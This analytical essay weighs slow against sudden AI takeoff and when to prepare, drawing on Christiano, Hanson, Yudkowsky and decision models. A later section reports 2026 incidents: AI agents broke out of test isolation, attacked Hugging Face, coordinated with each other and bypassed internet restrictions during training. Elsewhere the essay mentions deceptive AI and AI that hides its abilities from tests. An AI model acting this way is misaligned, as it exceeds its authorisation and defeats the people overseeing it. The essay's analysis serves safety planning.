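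How useful this evidence is depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it takes 15 years, firms can catch up, and the order seen in cybersecurity will be a poor guide to whether large social and economic change comes before AGI. If faster research shortens the wait to two or three years, the slow adoption in the Census survey becomes a much better guide. Anthropic's threshold is therefore more important evidence than OpenAI's three, even though it rests on a forecast and nobody outside the company can check most of the data behind it.

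The software figures also don't settle whether large economic change will come before AGI. If the need for human review and supervision holds back most of the gains, each improvement in reliability should release some of them, and output could rise noticeably before AI can do everything, as Christiano expects. But if companies keep a person involved until AI can do the whole job, most of the gains will come only after AGI, and then quickly. The first evidence of which is right may come from Anthropic, where by August agents were working six times as many hours as the people directing them.

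## What a forecast of gradual change implies for preparation

Governments, companies and safety researchers have to prepare before anybody knows whether AI takeoff will be slow or sudden. Astral Codex Ten compares what each would mean for them. A slow takeoff gives people time to learn from weaker AI, but the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states, with nobody in overall control. In a sudden takeoff, researchers have to finish their safety methods before the first dangerous system exists, without trial and error and while most people still think such AI is thirty years away. But whoever builds the system controls what happens next, and could act well without first persuading a legislature.

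The slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on influencing governments and companies, and the less on perfecting every technical detail now. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* adds that weaker AI might transform military and political conditions before AGI, which would favour building general influence over making specific plans. One reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten finds the gradual world more frightening because nobody can plan a decisive action years ahead if the world keeps changing, and because fairly crude AI might kill everyone before superintelligence arrives.

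### Safety research in a gradual takeoff

In a slow takeoff, companies will run into many alignment problems in products that aren't yet dangerous, and they will pay engineers to fix them. The people who work on AI safety today because they fear a catastrophe would then do only a small part of the safety research, so they would do best to look for problems that industry will neglect. For example, companies will obviously try using one AI to help check another's answers, so working out in advance where that method fails is more useful than developing it. In a sudden takeoff, the danger never looks much clearer than it does now, and the people who are already worried have to solve the whole problem.

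Small steps in capability between models also help. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that developers will probably use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, and that this is more likely to work if the next generation isn't far more capable than the last.

The main objection is that companies fix the problems they can see. If users complain about false answers, a company can train its model until the complaints stop, but some of the remaining answers may be false in ways that users don't notice. Years of commercial experience could then make people more confident without making AI much safer. This objection is serious for deception, since a deceptive AI looks well behaved. It matters less for flaws that show up in everyday use, such as those that led people to dislike news feeds designed to maximise clicks.

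Some research takes years no matter how many people work on it. If making AI safe takes six years and takeoff lasts five, researchers have to start before takeoff begins.

Researchers who think a slow takeoff is more likely may still have a reason to prepare for a sudden one. Suppose people will do 100,000 researcher-years of safety work if takeoff is slow and only 100 if it is sudden. One more researcher-year adds 0.001% to the total in the slow case and 1% in the sudden case. This reasoning fails if a sudden takeoff is almost hopeless. It is also a poor guide for governments, because their policies can change how sudden the takeoff is.

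Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades, recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb unexpected harm and recover from it. They would rather strengthen defences, for instance by using AI to find software flaws before attackers do, than keep powerful AI in a few hands, where one failure could affect everyone. This is good advice for harms that come as many small incidents, such as cyberattacks, but it offers much less protection against a single failure from which nobody recovers.

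### Hanson's case for waiting

If warnings will come in time, it may be better to do most of the preparation later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and resources already spent would not be available then. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that anything big had to be coordinated far in advance.

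Two years earlier, he had written in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that a sudden takeoff still seemed to be the main reason for society to worry now. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, from 2022, he observed that machine-learning systems were fairly close in ability and improving gradually. He didn't mind small groups studying unlikely disasters on small budgets, but he was puzzled by experts who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario and still thought early work on controlling AI was especially valuable.

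*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* argues in reply that the signs that justify starting work may already have appeared. It cites Christiano as someone who doubts a sudden takeoff but still considers the work urgent.

Another way of waiting is to leave hard problems to future AI, which may be much better at solving them. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this won't always work. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, along with new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare matters.

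Some of these problems could arrive before any AI able to solve them. In other cases, the AI might arrive before the problem but after the opportunity to use its advice has passed. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share power or territory in space while none of them knows who will come out ahead, because a country with a clear lead has less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend starting early on problems like these, improving how institutions make decisions, and making sure the right people get access to advanced AI soon enough to use it.

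### When waiting pays

A simple example shows how reliable warnings have to be for Hanson's advice to work. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a dangerous threshold arrives with probability 0.5, and being unprepared for it costs 100. Preparing now costs 10. Preparing after a warning costs only 4, because people know more by then and waste less effort. Let w be the chance that, if the threshold is coming, people get a warning they can use. Then

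expected cost of waiting = 0.5 × (4w + 100(1 − w)) = 50 − 48w

Waiting is better only if this is below 10, so w has to be more than 40/48, or about 83%.

The answer depends heavily on how bad it is to be unprepared:

| Cost of being unprepared | Waiting is better if the chance of a usable warning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0% |
| 30 | 38% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The case for waiting also depends on how likely AI is to cross the threshold. If the probability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, waiting would be no worse than preparing now, even if a warning were impossible. Hanson gave a sudden takeoff less than a 1% chance, so his advice is consistent with his forecast. People who think the danger is much more likely, or the loss much greater, have good reason to reject his advice.

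A warning is usable only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose the warning is equally likely to come at any point in the ten years before the threshold:

| Time needed to prepare | Chance of a usable warning | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 6.8 |
| 2 years | 80% | 11.6 |
| 5 years | 50% | 26 |

Preparing now still costs 10, so waiting is better only for work that takes less than about 20 months. If warnings came at most three years ahead, the limit would be six months. A company could add a safety test in six months, but countries could hardly negotiate and ratify a treaty.

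Governments can also spend money now to respond faster later. If preparation takes five years, waiting costs 26. Suppose that spending 1 now, on training inspectors and drafting laws, cuts preparation time to one year. The total expected cost is 7.8, which is less than either waiting or preparing fully now. This is the best argument for building institutions early, even for people who expect plenty of warning.

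The example understates the loss from waiting because it leaves out false alarms and assumes that people act on every warning that comes in time. If 90% of warnings come in time but people act on only 80% of those, w falls to 72% and the loss is about 15.

### Would people recognise a warning?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign short of AGI itself would make everyone agree it was time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but someone responded in only three of the eight groups of three. If each student in a group had acted independently, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time.

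Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected the evidence about AGI to remain like smoke, with respected experts still disagreeing about it when AGI was very close.

Even the people who go on to make a breakthrough can think it is distant or unlikely. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders usually know less than these people did, so their confidence that AGI is far away is even weaker evidence that it is.

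A commenter on the essay showed that a forecaster can be right and still give no warning. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, a forecaster should expect to wait 20 rolls before every roll, including the one that shows the 1. AGI might arrive this way if it depends on an unpredictable insight, but if it depends mostly on larger data centres, as Christiano's view suggests, people can watch them being built.

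Another commenter pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Governments could likewise choose a signal in advance, even a slightly arbitrary one, and practise responding to it.

### The comparison with Covid

Christiano had written that people would probably be "already freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied, in their 2021 exchange, that the world was freaking out about Covid too, but not in a way that led to sensible policy. He said the FDA was still working at its usual pace, and rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He thought that in a well-run world, investors would have built the factories before the pandemic.

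He also doubted that people respond in proportion to events. He didn't think a small plane flown into a building in 2000, killing 100 people, would have prompted anything like a scaled-down version of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. So small AI accidents may prompt very little action, even if they closely resemble a later catastrophe.

Christiano didn't answer the Covid point in that exchange, but others have, mainly by arguing that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. Governments had only weeks to deal with many new problems, whereas a slow takeoff would give them years to learn from mistakes. The counter-argument is that governments had years to apply the lessons of the 2003 SARS outbreak, caused by a related virus, and didn't. Many countries then wasted February 2020, when they could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests. *How humanity would respond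 to slow takeoff*, written towards the end of the pandemic, takes it as a guide to how people usually respond to a crisis.

The years after SARS are a better comparison for a slow takeoff than the first weeks of Covid, and they support Yudkowsky. But once the danger from Covid was visible, governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and companies had vaccines within a year. This suggests that people react strongly to harm they can see and poorly to earlier hints of it. If AI causes mass unemployment, governments may therefore do a lot about unemployment and very little about losing control of AI.

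### The responses of 2026

AI companies have now had serious accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

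OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had revealed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

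On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

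Christiano's side of the argument predicts this kind of learning. AI failed while it could still do only limited damage, and the companies made real sacrifices to fix the problem. But they decided for themselves when it was safe to continue, and the first round of fixes didn't prevent another escape.

Governments were much more reluctant to impose limits. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. At about the same time, the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported that he opposed restrictions. Earlier that month he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

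New York's RAISE Act, which sets binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The bill to outlaw superintelligence and the speed limits that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted were still proposals in late November. In July, the European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

Yudkowsky's essay looks partly right. Talking about superintelligence no longer makes people look foolish, since the heads of the leading companies do it. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and the president rejected limits, so people now discuss the danger openly without agreeing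 to act on it.

Hardly any of these responses were reactions to economic change. Accidents led to the training pauses, and a failed test led OpenAI to shelve a release. The calls for limits came mainly from fear of what more capable AI would do. The clearest response to economic change was much smaller. WXXI News reported in October that New York State had a commission examining AI's effects on the workforce. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies is harder to classify because it began, according to Axios, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

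People can therefore get serious warnings while output is still growing at its usual pace, so gradual economic change isn't the only way to learn from weaker AI. But AI that behaved well could change an economy enormously, and safety researchers might still learn little about how a more capable system would fail.

### Acting on a trigger

A government unwilling to restrict AI now could commit to doing so when an indicator reaches a set level. This should appeal to people who share Hanson's view, because it would impose few restrictions if the danger never came. It also provides the agreed signal that Yudkowsky thought would be missing. Critics object that a dangerous system may already have escaped by the time anyone confirms that AI has reached that level. For the commitment to work, people need enough time to measure the change, agree on what it means and respond.

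Economic growth is a poor trigger by this standard. In Davidson's model, with a three-year delay in adoption, world growth reaches 9% about two years before AI could automate all cognitive work. Waiting for a full year of data and another month for its publication would leave about 11 months. A lower growth threshold might be reached earlier but would cause false alarms, since world growth passed 5% in 2006 for reasons unrelated to AI.

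| Indicator | Would it come early enough? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in world output | Probably not | Slow adoption delays it, and ordinary booms can imitate it |
| Jobs most exposed to AI | Possibly | Economists dispute the cause of any change |
| Investment in AI | Yes, it has already risen | It depends on investors' hopes and says little about dates |
| Speed of AI research | Probably | Companies hold most of the data |
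| Dangerous behaviour in tests | Often | An AI that hides its abilities could pass |

A technical measure can also improve smoothly without showing when a dangerous ability will appear. This weakens OpenAI's proposal to base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Years earlier, the writer Gwern argued, in an objection that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, that people can't tell in advance from a particular score which skills a model will have. Regulators could still use perplexity to decide which models need closer testing, but they shouldn't treat staying short of the threshold as evidence that a model is safe.

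The speed of AI research is probably the most useful signal to prepare for automated research and what follows it, because it should change before the wider economy does. Outsiders would need access to the companies to measure it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit independent evaluators. But Amodei's speed limit would give evaluators at most 90 days with a new model before it helped to build its successor. A study as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would leave regulators only about two weeks to act on the findings.
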